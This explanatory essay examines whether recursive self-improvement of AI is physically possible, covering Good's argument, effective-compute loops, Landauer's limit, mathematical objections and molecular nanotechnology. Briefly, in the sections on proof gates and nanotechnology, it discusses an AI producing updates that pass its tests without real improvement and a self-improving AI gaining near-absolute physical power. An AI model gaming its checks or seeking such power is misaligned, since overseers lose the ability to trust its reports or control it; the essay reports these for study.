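# Whether recursive self-improvement of AI is physically possible, and how far away it is

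## What is recursive self-improvement, and what does it mean to call it possible?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The idea is almost as old as the study of artificial intelligence and for decades appeared mainly in speculative papers and science fiction, but Fortune (2026) now describes it as something that OpenAI and many other AI companies are actively pursuing. Some researchers expect it to compress years of AI progress into months or less, which is called an intelligence explosion. Others expect the process to stall, or to continue at a pace that few people outside the companies would notice. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because "recursive self-improvement" and "possible" each have more than one meaning.

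### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument takes up three sentences of a long paper that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. Set out in steps, with one addition, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
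2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Each new machine could design one that is better again, and better by enough for the series to continue.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good does not argue for Step 4, which is added here because the conclusion does not follow without it. Steps 1 to 3 support only a single round of improvement. If people managed to build the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine would be a better designer than they are, so it should be able to build something better than itself, provided that anything better can exist. These steps don't establish how large the gain would be, or whether the new machine's extra skill would be enough for the next design problem, which may well be harder.

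Recursive self-improvement can continue forever without producing a much better machine, if the gains shrink quickly enough. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better again, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a more familiar example, a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second time and nothing a few rounds later.

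Good considered the missing step in an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he asked whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He noted that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries sometimes do, but he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. In the 1965 paper, he remarks only that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, a machine at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. This is a guess about the cost of increasing ability near the human level, and it doesn't cover later machines in the series.

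His dates were wrong. In the earlier paper he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in the later one he thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. These errors count against his timing of the first machine, but they are no evidence about step 4, because nobody could test that step without such a machine.

The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise and named it the proportionality thesis. As Yampolskiy summarises it, increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation of AI. If the thesis is true, repeatedly designing a slightly better successor leads to a vastly better one. Yampolskiy thought the fundamental open problem of the subject was whether a system can intentionally invent one more capable than itself.

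### From rewriting code to building a successor

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement." Yudkowsky used it in a narrow sense. In his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he imagines programmers who ask an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, so the AI can install the new one and be more capable when it starts the next task.

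Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term for cases like this. He argued that humanity had improved its tools and institutions for thousands of years, but with brains that stayed roughly the same. He also didn't think self-modification was enough by itself. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes to itself and then stopped making progress. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him, replied that growth factors often reinforce one another without making growth accelerate.

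Present AI systems fit the 2008 picture badly. A language model's abilities lie in billions of numbers set by a training process, and nobody, including the model, can simply read those numbers and write better ones. But an AI system can help build the next model. Yampolskiy noted in 2015 that the word "self" was awkward here, since a system that replaces most of its own code is in effect creating a different system. He classed teams of people and AI programs under "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubted that this counted as self-improvement while the people in the team remained unenhanced.

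AI companies have often defined the term less strictly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that researchers who use AI to speed up AI research already have "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this differs from an AI autonomously updating its own code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the company's goal similarly broadly, as AI that helps to develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a stricter definition. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies the term to a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that no such system exists yet. By September 2026 the abbreviation "RSI" was so common that OpenAI published a piece on the subject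 without spelling it out, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed.

The broad sense is more useful for following the process from its beginnings, because it covers partial as well as full automation. Anthropic's stricter case, in which AI designs and trains its successor with no human doing necessary work, can be called a closed loop. The gap between the two senses is wide. *RSI Is the New AGI* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that many observers object that agents which carry out engineers' requests are a long way from agents which manage the whole endeavour. Two people can therefore agree on every fact even if one says recursive self-improvement has begun, meaning the broad process, and the other says it is years away, meaning the closed loop.

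### What there is to improve in a current model

A current model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Its developer first collects and filters data, mostly text and computer code. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the computer measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this process an enormous number of times. Later stages turn the predictor into a useful assistant. For mathematics and programming, as Salvaggio explains, developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the kind of text that led to correct answers.

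Researchers find out by experiment which data, network layout or training rule works best, because nobody can work it out on paper. They train small models with and without a change, compare the results, and apply the more promising changes to larger models. Anthropic divides this work into engineering, which includes writing the code and overseeing the training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Experiments, the main training run and customers' use of the finished models all compete for the same specialised chips in data centres.

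An AI system that could do this work could improve the data, the training rule, the layout of the network, the choice of experiments and the chips. Researchers measure much of the resulting progress as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A new training method that reaches the same performance with half the computation raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

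*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, estimates that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. This estimate combines three annual growth factors: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. Their product is a little over 11, which the paper rounds down to ten. Each factor is uncertain. For algorithms, the paper also cites an estimate of 6, which would double the total.

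They add that the gains in efficiency come largely from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Anthropic makes the same observation and is optimistic because its models are already good at trying a change, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That optimism is reasonable for the small changes, but whether AI systems could also make the rare large ones remains an open question.

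### The software loop and the two hardware loops

AI systems can feed back into this growth in three places. One is the software loop, in which they improve algorithms, data and training methods on a fixed stock of chips. The generation time, or the time one trip around the loop takes, can be short because a better training method is just code, which a company can start using at once. Of the DeepMind figures, this loop affects only the factor of 3 for algorithms.

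The two hardware loops act on the chips. In the chip design loop, AI systems design better chips for their successors to run on. A small part of this loop already exists. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-made improvements to the circuits of production chips. But each round has to wait until a factory makes the new chips and someone installs them. In the chip production loop, AI systems increase chip output by running or improving the factories and the machines and materials that supply them. This loop is slow because it requires construction, but it could keep adding computing power after software and chip designs had run out of improvements.

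A self-improvement loop can exist but have little effect. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed testing a loop's strength by asking how much faster the improvers would progress if they had a much better version of their own product to work with. Intel's engineers already designed chips on computers that ran on earlier chips, but Yudkowsky guessed that giving them computers from ten years in the future would only have cut the time it took chips to double in power from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. He then imagined engineers who ran as software on Intel's chips. Faster chips would make these engineers faster, so the feedback would be strong. Yudkowsky called this scenario wholly unrealistic as a forecast, but AI systems that do research are in the same position, at least for the thinking and coding parts of their work.

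### Four meanings of "possible"

People who ask whether recursive self-improvement is possible may have any of four claims in mind:

1. No law of nature forbids it.
2. People could build it.
3. It would accelerate.
4. It would change the physical world.

Calling recursive self-improvement physically possible means only that the laws of physics allow it, which is a weak claim. A road tunnel under the Atlantic is physically possible, but nobody is about to build one. Physics does limit computation, but a limit matters in practice only if it is near. Whether people could build a self-improving system is an engineering question, and the evidence on it has changed quickly. In 2015 Yampolskiy could still call self-improvement a purely theoretical concept with no working example. Whether progress would accelerate depends on whether AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining problems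 get harder. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction usually turns runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point automated AI research would start to slow.

The fourth claim depends on factories, laboratories and institutions, and is partly independent of the third. A self-improvement loop might transform industry over fifty years without ever accelerating, or it might accelerate sharply and improve the software in data centres while the world outside changed slowly.

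Writers often move from the claim that AI could improve itself to the claim that the wider world would then change quickly, without arguing for the second separately. In 1962, Good went straight from machines that design better machines to medicine making "giant strides every month". Anthropic separates the two claims. It considers a closed loop of self-improvement plausible, and expects that the availability of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods would then set the pace of AI development. But it denies that this alone would immediately change industrial production, social organisation or markets. It argues, for example, that a more intelligent system would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. It denies only that the change would be immediate, however, and thinks that capable robots might follow soon after.

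Nanotechnology entered the debate as a way around such delays. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default case a self-improving AI that reaches advanced nanotechnology as fast as the physical steps allow, and so acquires "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Nanotechnology here usually means molecular manufacturing, which builds objects by guiding individual molecules into chosen positions under programmed control. Without it, a self-improving AI would have to work through ordinary machines, factories and people.

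## Does any law of physics or mathematics forbid it?

No known law of physics or mathematics forbids recursive self-improvement. Physics does forbid endless improvement, and mathematics rules out some guarantees people might want from a self-improving system. These limits leave a lot of room for improvement, although researchers disagree about how much of it is achievable with chips like today's.

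### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, and some brains do AI research. Evolution produced the brain by random variation and selection, so a process with no understanding of intelligence can find an arrangement of matter that can do AI research. If machines did all the work of the people who now build AI systems, the self-improvement loop would be closed. Anyone who thinks physics forbids this therefore has to name something that brains do but no artificial device could do.

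This argument covers only human-level ability. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that human intelligence is already at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and could not digest enough food for two larger ones. But that limit comes from primate digestion, which doesn't constrain a data centre. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives several reasons to think the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, they can share ideas only through language, and evolution searches blindly. These reasons are plausible but don't prove that much greater intelligence can exist. Even if a machine were only as able as one good researcher, though, its owner could run thousands of copies of it day and night.

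The brain also doesn't show that people can build intelligence that uses little energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, so over thirty years it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an American home uses in one year. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. A server with eight chips of an earlier Nvidia design uses about 10 kilowatts, according to the physicist Dan Roberts in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*. At that rate, 100,000 chips use as much energy in under three minutes as a brain does in thirty years. Physics evidently allows intelligence on 20 watts in living tissue, but nobody knows how to achieve that in any other material.

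### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961 that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. To erase a bit, a computer puts a memory cell into a standard state, such as 0, whatever the cell held before. Because two possible states become one, the entropy of the cell falls, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. The computer therefore gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

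Davidson and colleagues turn this into a ceiling for AI chips:

1. One joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, which makes about 10.
3. A chip could therefore perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. The chips of early 2025 performed about 10¹³.

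The gap is a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The chip figure is still nearly current, because Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI trained one of 2026's strongest models on them. Even if the newest chips were ten times as efficient, the gap would still be more than five orders of magnitude.

The assumption of ten erasures per operation matters more. A conventional circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information. If each operation requires 300 erasures, the ceiling falls by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Real transistors also need a margin above Landauer's limit, because random heat would otherwise flip bits. Roberts reports estimates that engineers can shrink silicon transistors only another fourfold before such errors begin. Davidson and colleagues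 cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that the current kind of chip could improve 200-fold, which is about two of the six orders of magnitude, and the rest would need a different technology.

A reversible computer might get past this limit. Landauer's argument applies only to erasure, and a reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it need not erase anything along the way. Nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

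The brain is far below the ceiling. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations. Over thirty years at 20 watts, that is about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, a few times better than a current chip but more than half a million times worse than the ceiling. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, but under most of them the brain is still far below the ceiling.

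Other physical limits are very remote. Roberts calculates that about 10³⁷ graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, would collapse into a black hole under their own gravity. On his figures for weight and volume, such a computer would have the mass of more than 100 million suns. These limits rule out an AI with unlimited computing power, but he concludes that they probably don't matter to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, even a very powerful one.

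Physical limits also rule out one literal meaning of "singularity," in which capability becomes infinite at a definite date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) studies models in which the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power p. If p is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose p is 2, capability starts at 1, and it initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. It then reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 1,000 after 0.999 years, and infinity at the end of the year. A real system can't follow this curve to the end, because its power supply, memory and bandwidth cap the rate of improvement, but its capability could grow enormously before reaching those limits. Whether p exceeds 1 depends on diminishing returns to research, which Landauer's limit does not determine.

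### How much room the three loops have

Davidson and colleagues estimate separately how far each of the three improvement loops could raise effective compute before it ran into physical limits.

| Loop | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 (range 9 to 17) | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip design | About 2 with current technology, about 6 in all | Epoch's estimate and Landauer's limit |
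| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, about 14 with the Sun's whole output | Energy available to run chips |

For chip production, they estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. This share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by about 3,000, and solar collectors in space could multiply it by another billion. Together, the three loops allow 24 orders of magnitude of growth on Earth and 33 with the Sun's whole output. At the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year, growth would not reach even the smaller limit until the middle of the century.

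The figure for software is the largest and has the weakest basis. Davidson and colleagues guessed that training GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10²⁹ operations, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is 100,000 times their figure for a human lifetime, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude if a computation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain. They then added 4 to 12 more orders of magnitude for the ways a learner could beat the brain, based on work Davidson had not yet published, and took the midpoint.

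The real GPT-6 allows a rough check on the first step. At 10¹³ operations per joule and 1.25 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, so they would need more than two years at full speed to reach 10²⁹. OpenAI probably used at most a tenth of that number, which would cut the gap between the model and the brain to four orders of magnitude or fewer. The comparison also leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped the brain a child is born with, while a model starts training from random numbers, so part of the gap may reflect a head start that software can't easily copy.

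Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they have less confidence in its methods. But even a much lower figure would leave a lot of room for improvement. At the recent rate of a factor of three a year, software would take more than eight years to achieve a gain in efficiency of four orders of magnitude, or ten-thousandfold.

### Dettmers's case that the limits are close

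Dettmers thinks computers reach practical limits long before Landauer's limit. A computer has to move data to where it does arithmetic, and he says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, so chip designers now give almost all of a chip's area to memory. He says a designer could easily build a single chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to sustain that rate.

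On this view, GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic on shorter numbers, which went from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Dettmers expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027, and he expected scaling to last perhaps one or two more years. He also thinks the transformer is close to physically optimal. A superintelligence would therefore find little left to improve in hardware or software, and could fill gaps in capability but not extend the frontier.

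Dan Fu, who works on the low-level programs that run on AI chips, replied a week later. According to *Research POV* (2025), a summary by his employer, Together AI, he said that large training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that finished models often use less than 10 percent when they answer customers. He also argued that the models of 2025 were trained on old hardware and so revealed little about the newest chips. Both men kept their positions when they debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). The chip analyst Dylan Patel goes further. According to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he thinks engineers who design models, low-level programs and chips together can combine many twofold gains into a hundredfold one. Together AI sells computing power and Sequoia invests in AI companies, so both have an interest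 in optimism.

Fu's figures show that better software can still get more out of existing chips. Using those chips fully would get five times as much out of them in training and more than ten times as much in serving customers. The figures don't refute the argument about memory, though, since chips may be idle because they are waiting for data.

A reader of Dettmers's essay objected that it ignores analog devices such as memristors, which can store a number and compute with it in the same place. The objection matters because the essay's argument depends on the difficulty of moving data, and a machine built from such devices would move much less of it. The brain works in a similar way, so the difficulty of moving data in a GPU is specific to that design. But nobody has yet shown that analog devices can replace GPUs in large-scale training.

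Dettmers saw signs of a plateau in late 2025, but AI systems kept improving quickly through 2026, which counts against that part of his essay. Scaling also continued. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying that 400,000 more GPUs would come online after those that trained GPT-6 Astra. This growth is compatible with Dettmers's claim that further progress will need rapidly rising spending, and his deadline for scaling runs to the end of 2027.

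Dettmers's later work suggests that training methods still had room to improve. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a team of five trained programming agents on 32 GPUs, partly by skipping the expensive step of testing whether each training example was correct. Their baseline costs $500 to run and beats the previous best open-source method. The gain came from a better method on ordinary chips, though it did not advance the frontier because the agents learned from a larger model.

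Dettmers may be right about GPUs. If so, the chip design loop has perhaps two orders of magnitude of improvement left, or fewer, until someone develops a different technology. This would make self-improvement slower and more expensive, but not physically impossible.

### Getting out more intelligence than went in

*On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a short survey by Yampolskiy, covers most of the mathematical objections. One is that a self-improving system would be like a perpetual motion machine. If intelligence is a resource like energy, a system cannot produce extra intelligence from itself, just as a machine cannot produce extra energy.

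The comparison fails because nobody has found a conservation law for intelligence. Evolution is a counterexample to any simple version of such a law, since it produced intelligence from none. A self-improving AI would also take in electricity, data and the results of experiments, so it would not be an isolated system.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, it was able to solve it all along, because the rewriting was part of the solution. The sketch uses "cannot" in two senses. A student who cannot solve an equation today may learn to solve it with a year's study. If "cannot" means "could not even after any amount of self-modification," the conclusion is true, but it does not limit how much a program can gain.

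A more technical objection concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved that the complexity of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rewrites, because anyone who has the first program and the number n can run the process to get version n. The millionth version therefore contains at most about 20 bits more than the first. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

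But complexity is a poor measure of skill. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, played against itself, and within a day was stronger than the best existing chess program. Its complexity hardly rose, because the rules already determined everything it learned, but its play went from random to superhuman. Mahoney's bound also assumes that nothing comes in from outside, whereas real AI systems can collect new data.

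Information theory supplies a more serious version of the objection, because it applies to the common practice of training models on text that other models wrote. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the outside world. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a successor trained only to imitate its predecessor will at best reproduce it. Successive models may get worse as rare facts drop out and errors build up.

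Zenil and colleagues say their thesis is narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. In their view, a self-improving system needs some check that doesn't come from its own current output, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement of performance. The share of outside data can even shrink towards zero. In their simple model, if outside data makes up half of the first round, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, only 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 rounds. Developers already use outside checks when they train models on mathematics and programming. The objection therefore rules out improvement by pure self-imitation, but not by the usual methods.

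In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and reached a similar view. They found that self-improvement works best where the checks are most reliable. They also discuss a result that a program cannot rewrite itself into one that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. But an AI system does not need to solve such problems to become a better researcher, unless human researchers can already solve them.

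### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds have a power that no computer has, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument from 1989 onward. They started from a theorem of Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules that covers ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose claimed that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true. If so, the mathematician can do something that a machine working by those rules cannot. They argued that this holds for every such machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

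If brains do something that computers can't, the existence proof fails, because the brain is then no evidence that a computer could do AI research.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rules are consistent. The statement is true only if the rules never lead to a contradiction, so the mathematician has to know that they don't. People can know this for simple systems, but nobody could check it for a system as complicated as a human brain or a large AI model, and human reasoning contains plenty of contradictions. A machine can also prove, just as a person can, that the statement is true if the rules are consistent. Most philosophers and computer scientists therefore reject the argument.

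Penrose proposed that human insight comes from undiscovered physics at work in the brain. If he were right, engineers who understood that physics could in principle build a device that used it. Recursive self-improvement would then need a new kind of hardware, but no law of nature would forbid it.

### Proving that a successor is better

A self-improving system might change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design in 2003 and called it a Gödel machine. One part of the program does its ordinary work while another part searches for proofs about the program's own code. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would raise the program's expected future score, the program makes the rewrite. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

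Several theorems limit designs like this. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. So a program cannot prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy if both reason by the same rules. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring only approximate trust in the successor for a limited period.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on any automatic gate that decides which updates to accept. Stated simply, the proof goes as follows:

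1. The current program scores 0 on some task, and a program that outputs 1 would be an improvement.
2. Suppose a gate always reaches a verdict, accepts every real improvement and never accepts anything else.
3. Someone writes an update that runs the gate on the update's own code. If the gate accepts, the update outputs 0. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.
4. The gate is now wrong either way. It has accepted a useless update or rejected a good one.

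So no such gate can exist. Moser and colleagues show that random choices don't help, and that hiding the gate's code only makes the troublesome update harder to find. The update is contrived, but in practice an AI system that learns to predict its tests can similarly produce changes that pass them without being improvements.

The theorem rules out only a perfect gate, one that accepts every improvement and no bad updates. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and a more useful gate can accept some improvements while missing others. The Gödel machine is a gate of the second kind. Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements because its system contains no proof of them, but it could still find many others.

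A perfect gate is also possible if it only has to measure performance within a fixed time on a fixed number of candidates, because it can run them all. The trick in step 3 then fails, because an update that ran the whole gate inside itself would exceed the time limit. But this gate measures test scores, which may not reflect real quality. In an example from Moser and colleagues, a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but breaks its solution to another. After five updates, the program scores 5 but can solve only five of the original ten tasks. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

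This kind of drift is a danger for self-improving systems, but it doesn't make improvement impossible. Chen and colleagues describe an automated system that spent several weeks improving the later training stages of a language model with no human in the loop. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were rising while its results on an outside measure weren't, and it changed its search to account for this.

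*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also argues that an agent with limited computing power cannot itself certify that it, or its successor, will do well across all the tasks it has never seen. It can still get better at the tasks it tests. Engineers have improved aircraft and medicines for generations, and evolution has improved brains, without proof that each new version was better in every respect.

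Yampolskiy raises another worry, which he calls the Munchausen obstacle. A system might need more intelligence than it has to understand itself, just as a squirrel isn't intelligent enough to understand its own brain. Each gain in intelligence might also make the system more complicated, and so harder to understand. This would be a serious problem for an AI that improved itself by analysing its own mind. But AI developers already build better models by experiment, without that kind of understanding.

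### Problems that stay hard

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly problems get harder as they get bigger. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. The class NP contains those whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find. Yampolskiy concludes that we will only ever be able to solve such problems approximately, and that better solutions will have to come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

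For some tasks the limit is severe. Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to try every combination, and each added element doubles the number of combinations. A million times more computing power would then allow only 20 more elements. All 24 orders of magnitude in Davidson and colleagues' estimate for Earth would allow about 80. No amount of self-improvement would let an AI solve every problem by brute force or find a shortcut where none exists.

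The objection counts against self-improvement only if designing a better AI requires exact solutions to such problems, and experience suggests that it doesn't. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding exactly the right settings for a neural network is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, even for a network with three units. Developers still train networks with billions of settings, because they need good settings, not perfect ones. The theory also concerns the worst cases, and the cases found in practice are often much easier. Humans face the same limits on computation, yet they have kept improving AI systems.

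### Yampolskiy's convergence theory

Yampolskiy also suggests that self-improving systems would all end up with the same design, whatever they started from. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems would reach it by different routes. They would then shorten their code to run faster, until each found the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects the result to resemble AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so the systems would converge on a workable approximation.

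He presents this as an intuition and lists conditions under which it would fail, for example if there is no upper limit, or if several equally short programs reach it. The step about shortening code is also doubtful. A shorter program is often slower, because it has to recompute things that a longer one can store. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so a system could rarely know that it had found it. Even if the theory were true, the point where self-improvement stops could be far above human ability.

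## Is nanotechnology that builds with single molecules physically possible?

Living cells build with single molecules, so physics allows at least one kind of molecular manufacturing. People disagree about whether we could make rigid, dry machines that do the same with a far wider range of materials, quickly and almost without error. Nobody has built such a machine or shown that it is impossible, but in 2026 one laboratory reported carrying out several of the basic steps.

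### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or a few atoms across. Most products sold as nanotechnology, such as the fine particles in sunscreen or the circuits on a chip, come from ordinary chemistry or very small-scale printing, which handle atoms in bulk. A chip factory shines a pattern of light onto coated silicon and etches the pattern into it, without choosing where each atom goes. In molecular manufacturing, a machine would bring each molecule to a chosen place and form a chosen bond there.

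The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for machines that position molecules, but other researchers then applied it to almost anything small. Drexler says he renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to limit the confusion, in letters printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). The commercial success of nanoparticles and chips, which are also called nanotechnology, is therefore little evidence that his machines would work.

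### From Feynman to the nanofactory

The physicist Richard Feynman raised the idea in a 1959 talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). He imagined remote-controlled mechanical hands that would make hands a quarter of their size, which would in turn make smaller ones. If each set made ten copies, a billion of the smallest lathes made this way would together need less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He warned that the builders would have to restore precision at every stage, and that molecular attraction would make very small parts stick together.

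Feynman then asked whether people could eventually arrange individual atoms. He said the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom", though he excluded chemically unstable arrangements. He did not explain how a machine would make a chemical bond.

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed a route that starts from biology:

1. Chemists learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
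2. They assemble these proteins into machines that hold reactive molecules in position.
3. The protein machines build a second generation of machines out of stiff materials, with strong bonds in all three dimensions. These could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

At the time, nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler answered that designers only need to find some proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ were predictable, designers would have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

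His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* went much further. It described "assemblers" that "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. It also warned of "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves and consume the living world. His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, analysed a different design, a desktop factory in which computers control conveyors and positioning devices that join small parts into larger ones. By 2004 Drexler was arguing, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that such factories would be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating machines, so nobody would have a reason to build anything like a runaway replicator.

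### How a guided tip makes and breaks bonds

In a flask, molecules collide at random, and a chemist relies on some collisions being much more likely to cause a reaction than others. Position can replace much of this selection. A guided tip would work as follows:

1. The tip carries a molecule with a reactive end, known as the tool.
2. An arm moves the reactive end up to a chosen atom on the workpiece until a new bond forms.
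3. The arm pulls back, which stretches the bonds on both sides of the new connection until one of them breaks.
4. If the break is on the tool's side, the tool leaves a fragment behind. If it is inside the workpiece, the tool carries an atom away.

The pushing and pulling supply energy that heat would supply in a flask.

Heat also shakes the arm. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness s, thermal motion moves its tip by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, while a bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long. Along any one direction, the tip would be off by more than half a bond length about once in 5,000 tries. An arm four times as stiff would halve the typical distance and make the same error occur less than once in a trillion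 tries, because errors become rare very quickly as they grow relative to the typical distance. Cooling the arm from room temperature to 4 degrees above absolute zero shrinks the motion by a factor of nearly nine.

Thermal motion therefore doesn't rule out building with single molecules, but the machinery must be stiff or cold. This favours Drexler's second generation over his first, since proteins are much less stiff than diamond. Accurate positioning isn't enough, because a tool in exactly the right place can still form or break the wrong bond.

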